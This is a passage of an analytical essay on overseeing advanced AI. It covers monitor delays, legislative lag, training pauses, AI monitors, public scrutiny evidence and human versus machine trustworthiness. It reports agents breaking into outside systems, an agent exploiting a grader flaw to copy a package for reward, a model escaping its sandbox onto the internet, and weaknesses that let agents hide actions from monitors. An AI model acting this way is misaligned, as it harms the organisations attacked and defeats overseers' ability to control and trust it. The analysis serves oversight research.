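The agents' speed explains only part of this. They undid the repair of 8 July within a day, a clear case of people being too slow. But OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and had not switched it on for the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which is long enough for a person to stop a test. The company's claim needs some caution, because OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to find this sort of behavior after studying the incident. In the Medicare case, the four weeks between learning of the breach and reporting it had nothing to do with machine speed.

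Detection times also describe only the incidents that somebody detected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without the email. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to limit their independent investigation to events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May.

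Detection can improve quickly once people take it seriously. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that it told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

### The wait for a law

Legislatures work on a longer timescale. Suppose AI can complete 16-hour tasks today, and a legislature passes a law based on that ability. The law takes effect 18 months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will have grown about 23-fold by then, to about nine working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, the rate that Kwa and colleagues found for the years since 2019, it will have grown about 6-fold, to a little more than two working weeks.

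An eighteen-month wait is not unusual. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but after an amendment in July 2026, Article 14 will not apply to any high-risk system until December 2027, 40 months after the Act came into force. At the faster rate, 40 months is enough time for ten doublings, a thousandfold increase.

All this assumes that the trend holds, and its rate is uncertain. METR (2026) measured a doubling time of only 89 days for the period from 2024, which would give about 71-fold growth in 18 months. Other evidence suggests slower progress. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can mark, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October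 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible statistical model. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, so a model that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown.

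Even at 6-fold, a law that names a particular test or lists the dangerous things that models can do will probably be out of date by the time it takes effect. A duty to report incidents within two days would stay useful much longer, as would a power for an agency to change the tests without a new law. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement.

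### Is it easier to check than to do?

An overseer can be less capable than the system they oversee if its work is easy to check. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and anybody can check a completed sudoku. AI may also advance fastest where checking is easy, because companies train models partly by rewarding success. This works best when a computer can verify success automatically, as in much of coding and mathematics. When nobody can tell good work from bad, companies have less to train on. METR's November results fit this account.

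But often only the answer is easy to check. OpenAI describes an agent it asked to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the system that tested its work, used it to get at the original package, copied the package and received a high reward. The copy would pass any test of whether the package worked. During the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks but kept going because they wrongly believed the marking system also checked how they had reached those answers. An overseer who looked only at the answers would have seen nothing wrong.

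To catch such behavior, a reviewer has to examine every step the agent took without knowing what the fault would look like. This is much harder than checking a sudoku, because the reviewer has to look everywhere to certify that there are no hidden flaws, and an attacker needs only one. OpenAI says it is now training models with graders that assess how an agent completed a task. This should help, but the graders have to detect misconduct that nobody has seen before.

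### Slowing the process down

Overseers who can't work faster can pause the systems they watch to give themselves time. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, because confusion then leads to a pause. But each pause interrupts work, so a team that gets many false alarms will want to make the monitor less sensitive.

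OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cyber capabilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems too, said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

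OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The largest run had restarted barely three weeks earlier, so the first pause had not made the training environment secure. But OpenAI responded much faster this time, stopping the affected run and beginning the wider pause on the day of the incident. In the summer, it had taken roughly eight weeks from the first internal sighting to react effectively.

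During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October, so the pause clearly did more than delay training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as concluding that agents had no way to get online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That conclusion doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

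OpenAI's two pauses could have delayed progress by 25 days at most, about a fifth of a four-month doubling. They show only that a company can slow itself when its own staff are alarmed. OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

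A pause that gave a legislature time to catch up would have to last months or years and bind every leading developer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed. Nothing in 2026 tested whether the companies would stop for that long or whether a government could make them.

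### Help from AI

People also already use AI to watch AI to a large extent. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for past misconduct, more than any human staff could read. Its models help, running on about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The search of old records that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, since even 30 minutes may be too long to wait.

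The person at the end of this process reads the monitor's reports, so automation bias returns. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged questions with help from an AI that was right most of the time, and finds that helping such judges become more accurate is hard. A monitor is this kind of assistant. If it has been right a thousand times, its overseer will barely question the next report and will not see what that report leaves out.

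People therefore have to trust the monitor, even though structural schemes were supposed to make trusting a machine unnecessary. The monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. It may also miss some of the model's actions. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

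Trusting a monitor requires less than trusting an AGI to run an economy. A monitor needs to report accurately, but it doesn't need the power to act or any good values beyond honesty. Its makers can choose an older, weaker model that they understand better, and test it with planted violations, as Ann tested Bob with the till. But a weaker model may not understand what a stronger one is doing, and AI has so far been little help in thinking of new violations to plant, as METR's staff found when they asked models to design evaluations.

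## Can public scrutiny make up for weak institutions?

Plans that ultimately rely on voters, such as Hibbard's, are attractive partly because nobody can dismiss the public, whereas a company can drop an evaluator and a president can remove a regulator. But openness protects people only if someone releases the information, someone else understands it, enough people care and have a way to act, and those in power respond.

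Suppose these steps have chances of 90%, 50%, 20%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all five happening is then 2.7%. Releasing everything would raise it to 3%, while doubling the chance that enough people care would raise it to 5.4%. These figures are invented, but they show why campaigns for disclosure can succeed completely and still change little.

### Open code and open weights

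Linus's law, that enough eyes make all bugs shallow, assumes that people who can read the code will do so. OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites, is a counterexample. One feature lets a computer test its connection to a server by sending a short message, stating its length and asking the server to send it back. Versions released from March 2012 did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

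Anyone could have read the faulty lines in OpenSSL, but two years passed before a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw. It became public in April 2014 as Heartbleed, when by one estimate about 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable. Very few people had been checking the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received roughly $2,000 a year in donations, and each company that depended on it could assume that somebody else was checking. After Heartbleed, several of these companies began to pay for the work.

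In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Jia Tan had spent more than two years making helpful contributions to the project, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its tired volunteer maintainer to share control. Once trusted, Jia Tan released versions that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. He published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first bad release and before the backdoor had reached most systems.

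Jia Tan, who may have been more than one person, could take over because open projects accept help from strangers. The same openness let Freund trace the fault to its source, because he was free to look. But Freund started from a symptom, and a better-written backdoor might not have produced one. Reading the ordinary source code would not have revealed much either, because Jia Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as damaged test data.

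The weights of a neural network are more like that test data than like ordinary source code. A programmer writes each line of a program for a reason, so a reader can find a missing length check. A large language model has billions of weights, which training sets automatically, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "obey this person". Outsiders with the weights can still test the model without the developer's permission, retrain it, or study its internal activity. This is valuable, but it is closer to experimenting than to proofreading. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some simple kinds of model a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with the weights and the training data. Their proof does not cover today's large models, but it gives no reason to think that backdoors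 in them would be detectable.

Willison describes a July 2026 letter whose signers defended open-weights models by citing the record of open-source software. That record is good evidence that openness spreads useful technology, but much weaker evidence that outsiders will find a hidden loyalty in a model. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks, though the company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

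### Roads in Java

Most people will never read code or weights. They depend on reports from those who do, so it matters how the public responds to those reports. The best evidence on this comes from research on corruption.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared government audits with monitoring by villagers in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money in 2003. He told officials in randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In villages chosen by a separate random draw, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in half of these villages they included an anonymous comment form. Engineers later dug samples from the roads and checked local prices and wages, so that Olken could compare the real cost with what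 officials claimed to have spent.

About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages without a promised audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but they reduced the missing share by at most three percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The villagers did watch what concerned them personally. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. This may be because a worker who exposes stolen wages may get his own money back, while a villager who exposes missing gravel shares the benefit of a better road with some 2,500 other adults. Comment forms reduced theft only where schools distributed them. Neighborhood heads seem to have favored people who would comment kindly on the project when they handed out the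 forms.

The auditors did better than the public in these results, but they relied on the public too. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and they mainly had to fear auditors reading the findings aloud at an open meeting. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in those villages. Officials also adapted by giving work to relatives, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

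Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in audited villages. Villagers there may have left the monitoring to the auditors. This finding needs some caution because it comes from dividing an old experiment into subgroups. If it is right, public monitoring is most useful where institutions are weakest, a pattern hidden by Olken's averages.

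### Voters in Brazil and elsewhere

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to choose towns by lottery and audit their use of federal money. It published the results and sent them to the media. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 towns whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. They compared towns audited before the election with towns audited after it, whose voters could not have known the results when they voted.

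On average, the audits made no significant difference to re-election. But among mayors with two corrupt violations, publication before the election lowered the chance of re-election by seven percentage points, or 17%. With three violations, it lowered the chance by almost fourteen points. Local radio made voters respond more strongly to both good and bad reports. In a town with one station, a report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance by eleven points, while in towns with local radio, a clean report raised it by seventeen. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and to have punished only mayors who were more corrupt than that. The lottery determined when auditors came, but not which towns had radio or dishonest mayors, so these comparisons are less reliable than a pure experiment. They did hold up when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences such as education and political competition.

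A later and larger project, Metaketa, found that informing voters about their politicians had almost no effect. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. The researchers planned seven coordinated trials and committed in advance to analysing them together. Six went ahead, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda (which had two). Within two months of an election, researchers gave individual voters accurate information about their politicians' performance by flyer, text message or video.

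Across about 24,000 observations, good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news also raised it, by an estimated 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Voters had plenty to learn, since their earlier opinions of politicians were almost unrelated to the facts. But on average the information did not change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort, and some voters had trouble understanding it.

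The Brazilian audits and the Metaketa trials conflict less than they appear to. Ferraz and Finan measured who won, while Dunning and colleagues measured how individuals said they had voted. The Metaketa results do not exclude a two-point shift in the vote, which could change quite a few winners in close races. The mayor of one small Brazilian town lost by 200 votes after his opponent showed the audit report on a large screen in the town centre.

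That opponent probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Metaketa researchers informed people privately. In Brazil, radio hosts and rival candidates told whole towns, so each voter knew that the others knew, and the rivals, who had a strong interest in the result, kept repeating the story. Three of the Metaketa teams also tried public meetings or similar settings. Their combined results showed a significant effect for good news but not for bad news, and the effect for good news came mainly from one trial. The seriousness of the charge seems to explain less of the difference, because researchers in the Metaketa trial in Brazil also told voters whether auditors had rejected the mayor's accounts.

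In a road-building experiment in Indonesia, monitoring by villagers reduced the theft of wages but not of materials such as gravel. Protection from a dangerous AI is more like the gravel, because everyone shares the benefit. People will probably watch closely for AI that takes their jobs or leaks their medical records, and much less closely for AI that might escape its developer's control. Publishing information may not be enough either. In the Metaketa trials, giving voters information about politicians' performance, often on flyers, had no detectable effect on votes overall. A risk report posted on a company's website is similar unless a journalist, a competitor or a candidate takes it up. Even then, voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, so they have to rely on legislators, whom the industry also lobbies.

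### Can AI out-argue the public's defenders?

AI may also change what people believe about the information they receive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The control condition was a chat with an AI about a neutral topic.

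The human persuaders were experienced and had good incentives. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

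| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence, while canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence.

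The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

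This is bad for the second of the five steps, understanding, but there are several reasons to doubt that it makes public scrutiny impossible. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. The human effect on opinion had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes typing to a stranger. Real voters can leave the conversation, and they may trust a friend or a doctor more than a stream of facts. Campaigns on both sides can use the same models, and a well-informed model could leave people knowing more.

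That last defence depends on who supplies the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could decide which positions its models will argue for, which would give it influence even if every campaign had equal access to them. The problem is worse when the subject is AI itself, because many people now ask chatbots to explain the news, and a company under scrutiny may also supply the explanation of what it did. Without lying, the company could sway opinion through a slightly more reassuring choice of facts, repeated over millions of conversations. Nobody has yet tested whether repetition stops the effect from fading.

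### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Persuasion might stop people from wanting to act, and AI could also weaken their power to make a government respond when they do act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover or a hostile machine. States look after citizens partly because they need them to work and pay taxes. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, a government loses some of its reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them. A plotter who replaces soldiers with robots intends to make the state less dependent on people, but the same thing could happen if each employer and ministry simply chooses the cheaper option.

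In 2024 the US government raised about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If AI replaced most paid work and Congress taxed AI companies instead, the treasury might be richer than before, but a few companies would provide most of its revenue. Those companies could threaten to move or slow their investment, while people without jobs would have no work to withhold in a strike.

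Pensioners show that legal rights can outlast economic usefulness, at least for a minority with working children and grandchildren. Most of them do no paid work, but democracies still spend enormous sums on them because they vote. No country has yet tested this with nearly everyone out of work. Rights may also last through habit, but they may be very hard to recover if a government takes them away, because people would no longer have the strikes and tax revolts that earlier generations used to win them.

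Oil states offer a rough test, since their rulers can pay for a government without taxing many people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries from 1800 to 2006, found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If oil is a fair guide, countries with strong institutions could survive the change, and those with weak institutions would be in more danger. The comparison may be too optimistic, though, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers, clerks and doctors.

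*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because people who are losing their incomes keep their votes for a long time and could block data centres, tax automation or elect politicians who promise to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition between countries would put the first to slow down at a disadvantage. But they also call for international coordination and regulation, so they do not think the outcome is inevitable. If they are right, the best time for the public to demand lasting rights over AI is while governments still depend on people's work.

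### Polls and petitions

Most Americans say they want caution. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a poll that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favored continuing fast development with little regulation.

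The wording makes agreement easy. Few people will tell a pollster that they want a machine nobody has shown to be safe, and the 64% includes both people who would ban the technology forever and people who expect to welcome it after some tests. Neither question covered what people would give up or whether they would change their vote. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly any mentioned AI. A legislator who defies an 80% majority on a subject that few voters think about may face no consequences.

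Campaigners have tried to turn this mild agreement into something firmer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. More than 50,000 people soon signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. But signing takes little effort, and the signers had no special knowledge of what was happening inside the laboratories.

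AI company employees do have that knowledge. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. The Hill reported that six of them remained anonymous. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them.

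In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces the letter, whose signers warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought this far too soft. He said that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once, and he asked how stronger oversight would solve the problem.

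The signers made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted by Mowshowitz that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. On a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of 1,134 signers withheld their names, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement. An employee who signs what the chief executive has signed takes little risk, so the letter is better evidence of what insiders believe than of how freely they can speak. Telling outsiders something the company wants to keep quiet is a harder test of that freedom, and two of the people OpenAI dismissed that October believed they had lost their jobs for something close to that.

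The letter helped make a slowdown respectable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, the day after the letter was published, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development. By September, Amodei was calling for a voluntary slowdown. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the attack on Hugging Face had become public less than two weeks before the letter, and OpenAI gave that attack as one reason for its own pauses.

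On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026). They called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe and urged the companies to work together on it. This political response was awkward because the employees had asked the government to organise a slowdown, and legislators were now asking the companies to do it.

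Companies and state legislators both had reasons to leave the job to someone else. Companies that agree with each other to hold back products may break competition law, as one of the OpenAI signers mentioned, and state legislators cannot negotiate with China. The federal government is better placed to handle both problems. But Trump opposed a slowdown, and the White House Accord would not create the tools for pacing that the employees had asked for.

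## Is it harder to make people trustworthy than to make machines trustworthy?

Regulators, evaluators and voters all have serious weaknesses as overseers, but so do machines. If people are much easier to make trustworthy than machines, structural schemes are right to rely mostly on people.

"Making people trustworthy" can mean giving people good values, so that they behave well when nobody is looking. It can also mean building institutions that get people with ordinary values to behave well, or keeping people reliable after they gain more power than anyone has had before.

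Diplomats at the United Nations in New York did not have to pay parking fines, and between 1997 and 2002 they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from some countries, including Norway and Sweden, had no unpaid tickets, while those from a few others averaged more than a hundred each per year. In late 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. The diplomats' values differed widely, but a modest penalty was enough to change their behaviour without anyone having to change those values. Someone who controlled an AGI, however, might be as free from penalties as the diplomats were before the change, and might also be able to stop anyone from introducing them.

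Machines raise the same three problems. Developers can try to give an AI good values, or they can watch and restrain an AI whose values they doubt. Either method might work on today's models but fail on much more capable ones.

### People and machines compared

| | People | AI systems | Easier to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of motives | Others share most of them and have long experience of the rest | Training produces them, and they may be unlike any human motive | People |
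| Inspection and modification | Nobody can read a mind or rewrite its values | Developers can record every calculation and retrain the model, but understand little of what they record | AI |
| Repeated testing | A person remembers the first test | Fresh copies can face thousands of tests, though they may recognise them as tests | AI |
| Copying | Nobody can duplicate a good official or a bad one | One model can fill every post, whether it is good or bad | Neither |
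| Speed | Others usually have time to notice and object | It may act before anyone can react | People |
| Mortality | Tyrants die, and their successors may be milder | It has no natural lifespan | People |
| Dependence on others | A ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers | It needs people to run power stations and chip factories, for now | People |
| Response to punishment | Most people fear prison and disgrace | Retraining changes behavior, but may teach concealment | People |

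People seem easier to trust on five of the eight counts. Society also has centuries of experience in dealing with human dishonesty, which gave rise to courts, audits and elections.

But several of these advantages apply only to people who don't control an AGI. Someone who does could act at machine speed, replace soldiers and officials with AI, and have little to fear from a court. Even mortality might matter less, since a ruler could leave behind machines that keep carrying out his wishes. His motives would still be familiar, which is a real advantage, but familiar motives haven't stopped people from becoming tyrants.

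### Can anyone instill good values?

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that it is difficult to write good values into a machine because moral philosophy has no satisfactory formal account of human values, and every theory so far would have bad consequences if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they want only things that are easy to provide. Parents can manage without a formal account because children already have some capacity for sympathy and shame. An AI may have neither, though a language model learns a lot about human morality from what people have written.

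But upbringing doesn't reliably make people trustworthy. In 2010, the Social and Character Development Research Consortium published a trial of seven programmes meant to improve children's character and behaviour in 84 American primary schools. On average, the programmes made no difference. This suggests that nobody knows how to do moral education much better than schools already do. It doesn't prove that moral education is useless, because many of the comparison schools ran similar activities of their own.

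In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed a more radical remedy, calling for research into drugs or other biological treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair. They argued that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care mainly about those near them and about the near future. Modern technology lets a few people harm millions, and it is generally easier to do great harm than great good. They doubted that education alone would make people moral enough in time to handle this power.

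The hormone oxytocin was one of the early candidates. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) had participants decide how much money to entrust to a stranger, who could return some of it or keep it all. Of those who inhaled oxytocin, 45% entrusted the maximum, compared with 21% of those who inhaled a placebo. But this comparison included only 58 people, and Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) found no such effect when they repeated the experiment with several hundred. Even in the original study, oxytocin made people more trusting but did not make the strangers return more money. That would not have been much use for overseers, since an overseer who trusts more readily is probably a worse one.

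The philosopher John Harris objected that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and with it the point of doing right. Persson and Savulescu replied that a person who is naturally too kind to commit murder is no less free than anyone else. That seems a fair answer to Harris, but moral enhancement would also be hard to put into practice. Flawed people would have to choose the treatment, decide what counts as an improvement and persuade the powerful to take it, though rulers who planned to misuse AGI would be the least willing.

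Entrenched interests cause the same difficulty for ordinary reforms. Legislators have to vote for limits on the donations they receive, and companies lobby against audits that might embarrass them. Developers, by contrast, can retrain today's AI models without the models' agreement. Societies also can't retrain a bad official, so they mostly try to pick people who already have a good record. This works reasonably well for judges and pilots, whose next job resembles their last one, but nobody has a record of controlling an AGI.

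### Corporations as a test case

Katja Grace (2022), who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, compared AI with corporations in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The argument she criticised has three steps: people will build AIs that pursue goals, those goals will probably conflict with human ones, and systems far more capable than people will get their way. Grace pointed out that each step also seems to apply to corporations. A corporation pursues goals, profit matches human welfare only roughly, and a firm with thousands of employees can do far more than any individual. Yet corporations have not destroyed the world, so she argued that if AI is different, the case for AI risk should include whatever makes it different.

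Corporations plausibly differ from AGI in several ways. They consist of people, who can refuse, leak or resign, and who would not want to live in a ruined world either. Their departments often work against one another. Even a large firm's best engineer is only a very good engineer, whereas an AGI might be more intelligent than any person. Grace's comparison is therefore useful evidence that institutions can keep powerful organisations tolerable without giving them good values. It is less reassuring about the future, because most of these differences come from the human staff, and a company that replaces its staff with AI will lose those differences.

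Organisations made entirely of AI may also have problems. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of agents working alone. People have long noticed something similar in human organisations, where each member can do a small part of something that none of them would have done alone.

### Does power change how people behave?

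The most famous evidence that power corrupts is weak. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned students to play guards and prisoners, and some of the guards became cruel within days. The historian Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (2006) ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

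Laboratory studies of smaller effects have also been hard to replicate. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some participants to recall having power over another person and others to recall someone having power over them. Those who recalled having power were worse at taking another person's point of view. When asked to draw an E on their own foreheads, 33% of them drew it backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated a related experiment from the same paper with about 3,000 people and found practically no effect.

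But recalling power for a few minutes is very different from having it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave participants real control over other people's payments. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. An honesty test taken beforehand predicted how leaders behaved at first, but power affected honest leaders too. The stakes were small, though, and the leaders were mostly students who would never see their followers again.

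Field evidence suggests that accountability matters at least as much as power. Ferraz and Finan (2011), using the Brazilian audits, found that mayors who could stand for re-election stole 27% less than those in their last permitted term, though both groups had the same powers. Mayors in their last term had more experience of stealing, or of hiding it, and Ferraz and Finan tried to account for this by comparing them with first-term mayors who later won re-election.

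Removing the consequences of bad behavior makes some people behave worse, while others, like the Norwegian diplomats, go on behaving well, so it is too strong to say that power turns good people bad. The people who go on behaving well give some hope for AGI, but putting one of the others in charge could be enough to cause a disaster. None of these studies involved anything close to the power an AGI might give its controllers, and that much power could have far larger effects.

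### Would good values survive?

A person may also have values that are good enough for ordinary life but not for unlimited power. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why Yudkowsky's fear of an AGI with almost the right values should apply only to machines. People's values differ too, and may differ more after long reflection. If slightly different values lead to disaster when a powerful mind pursues them to the limit, handing the future to another person could also be disastrous.

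For example, suppose Maria rates a society by multiplying its happiness by its freedom, while Peter adds the two. Both prefer a society that scores 6 on each to one that scores 4 and 5, and they might agree about politics all their lives. But if a technology could raise happiness to 1,000 by reducing freedom to zero, Peter would rate the result 1,000 and Maria would rate it zero.

The example leaves out the fact that most people care about what others want. If Peter gives some weight to Maria's objections, he may leave her part of the world to run as she likes. The argument can also work in reverse. Since people live with one another's differences fairly well, perhaps small errors in an AI's values are less dangerous than Yudkowsky thought. But people manage this partly because no one has been able to impose his own values on everyone else. Carlsmith's comparison is a good reason to keep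 power divided, whether people or AIs hold it.

People's values could also change after they get the power. In two December 2018 posts listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page, computer engineer Wei Dai argued that researchers should stop assuming that people are safe. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and are especially vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai thought human judgment probably has the same weaknesses, because people developed it in a narrow range of circumstances.

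An AI could expose these weaknesses while trying to help. It might give users so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. If they ask for what they would like most, it may find whatever they are worst at resisting, such as a far more addictive game. If they ask for moral advice, it may produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

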